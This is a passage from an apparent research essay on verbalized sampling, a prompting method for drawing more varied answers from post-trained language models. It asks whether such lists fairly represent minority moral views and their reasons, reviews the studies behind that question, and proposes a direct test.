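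Karouzos and colleagues based their conclusion on making Olmo 3 answer without its chain of thought. That experiment provides little evidence about verbalized sampling, which they did not test and which changes the question. Xu and Zhang also found that some changes to a model's reasoning can increase variety, at least in Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models.

The evidence supports the claim that post-trained models can still produce many answers they rarely give by default, but not that they retain the original distribution intact. Even with verbalized sampling, Tulu's poems remained about 15 points less diverse than the base model's. A capable model could also write a varied list from general knowledge, much as a person can list arguments they would never make.

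### Minority views with their own reasons

A longer list of answers to a moral question is useful only if it represents the views on that question. Suppose verbalized sampling returns "Tell her gently, because she has a right to know and would feel betrayed if she found out" with a probability of 0.85, and "Lie to her" with 0.15. The list includes both verdicts but gives a reason for only one. A better second entry would be "Say he is well, because she can do nothing for him now and is asking for peace more than for news". Counting verdicts would give the list the same score with either second entry.

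Users may also misread the numbers in the list, taking a probability of 0.15 to mean that a view is probably mistaken when it was meant to show that fewer people hold it. Asking for low-probability answers would bring in more unusual views, but those answers include careless and cruel advice as well as thoughtful minority positions, and their probabilities don't show which is which.

There is little direct evidence on these points. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on creative writing, factual lists, mathematics problems and simulated conversations about donating to charity, but not on moral dilemmas. The charity conversations are the closest to a moral dilemma. With verbalized sampling, the simulated people resisted and changed their minds more often, and they gave amounts closer to what real participants gave. These results concern behaviour, so they don't show whether the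 model can explain a moral view it rarely expresses.

Yao's study covers contested opinions in free text but did not include verbalized sampling. It measured the range of opinions but not how common each one was, and Yao notes that the measures could reward implausible or off-topic opinions. Xu and Zhang used multiple-choice questions, so the answers included no reasons. Russo and colleagues examined both verdicts and reasons, but their prompts told the model which values to consider, which partly guaranteed more varied values in the explanations.

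A direct test could use dilemmas on which surveys have measured opinion. Researchers would compare a direct request, a plain list and verbalized sampling on the same model, and ask people who hold each view whether the model presents their reasons fairly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have already used similar ratings to judge single answers.

None of these prompts changes the default answer. A child who just asks whether to tell her about the brother still gets the usual advice, because the weights are the same and the child has no reason to ask for five replies with probabilities. A developer could run verbalized sampling in the background and show each user one reply from the list. The advice would then reflect several views across many users, but each person would receive one at random and would not know that the others existed. Russo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own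 method, since people often see only one reply. They suggest that future work combine several moral perspectives in one response.
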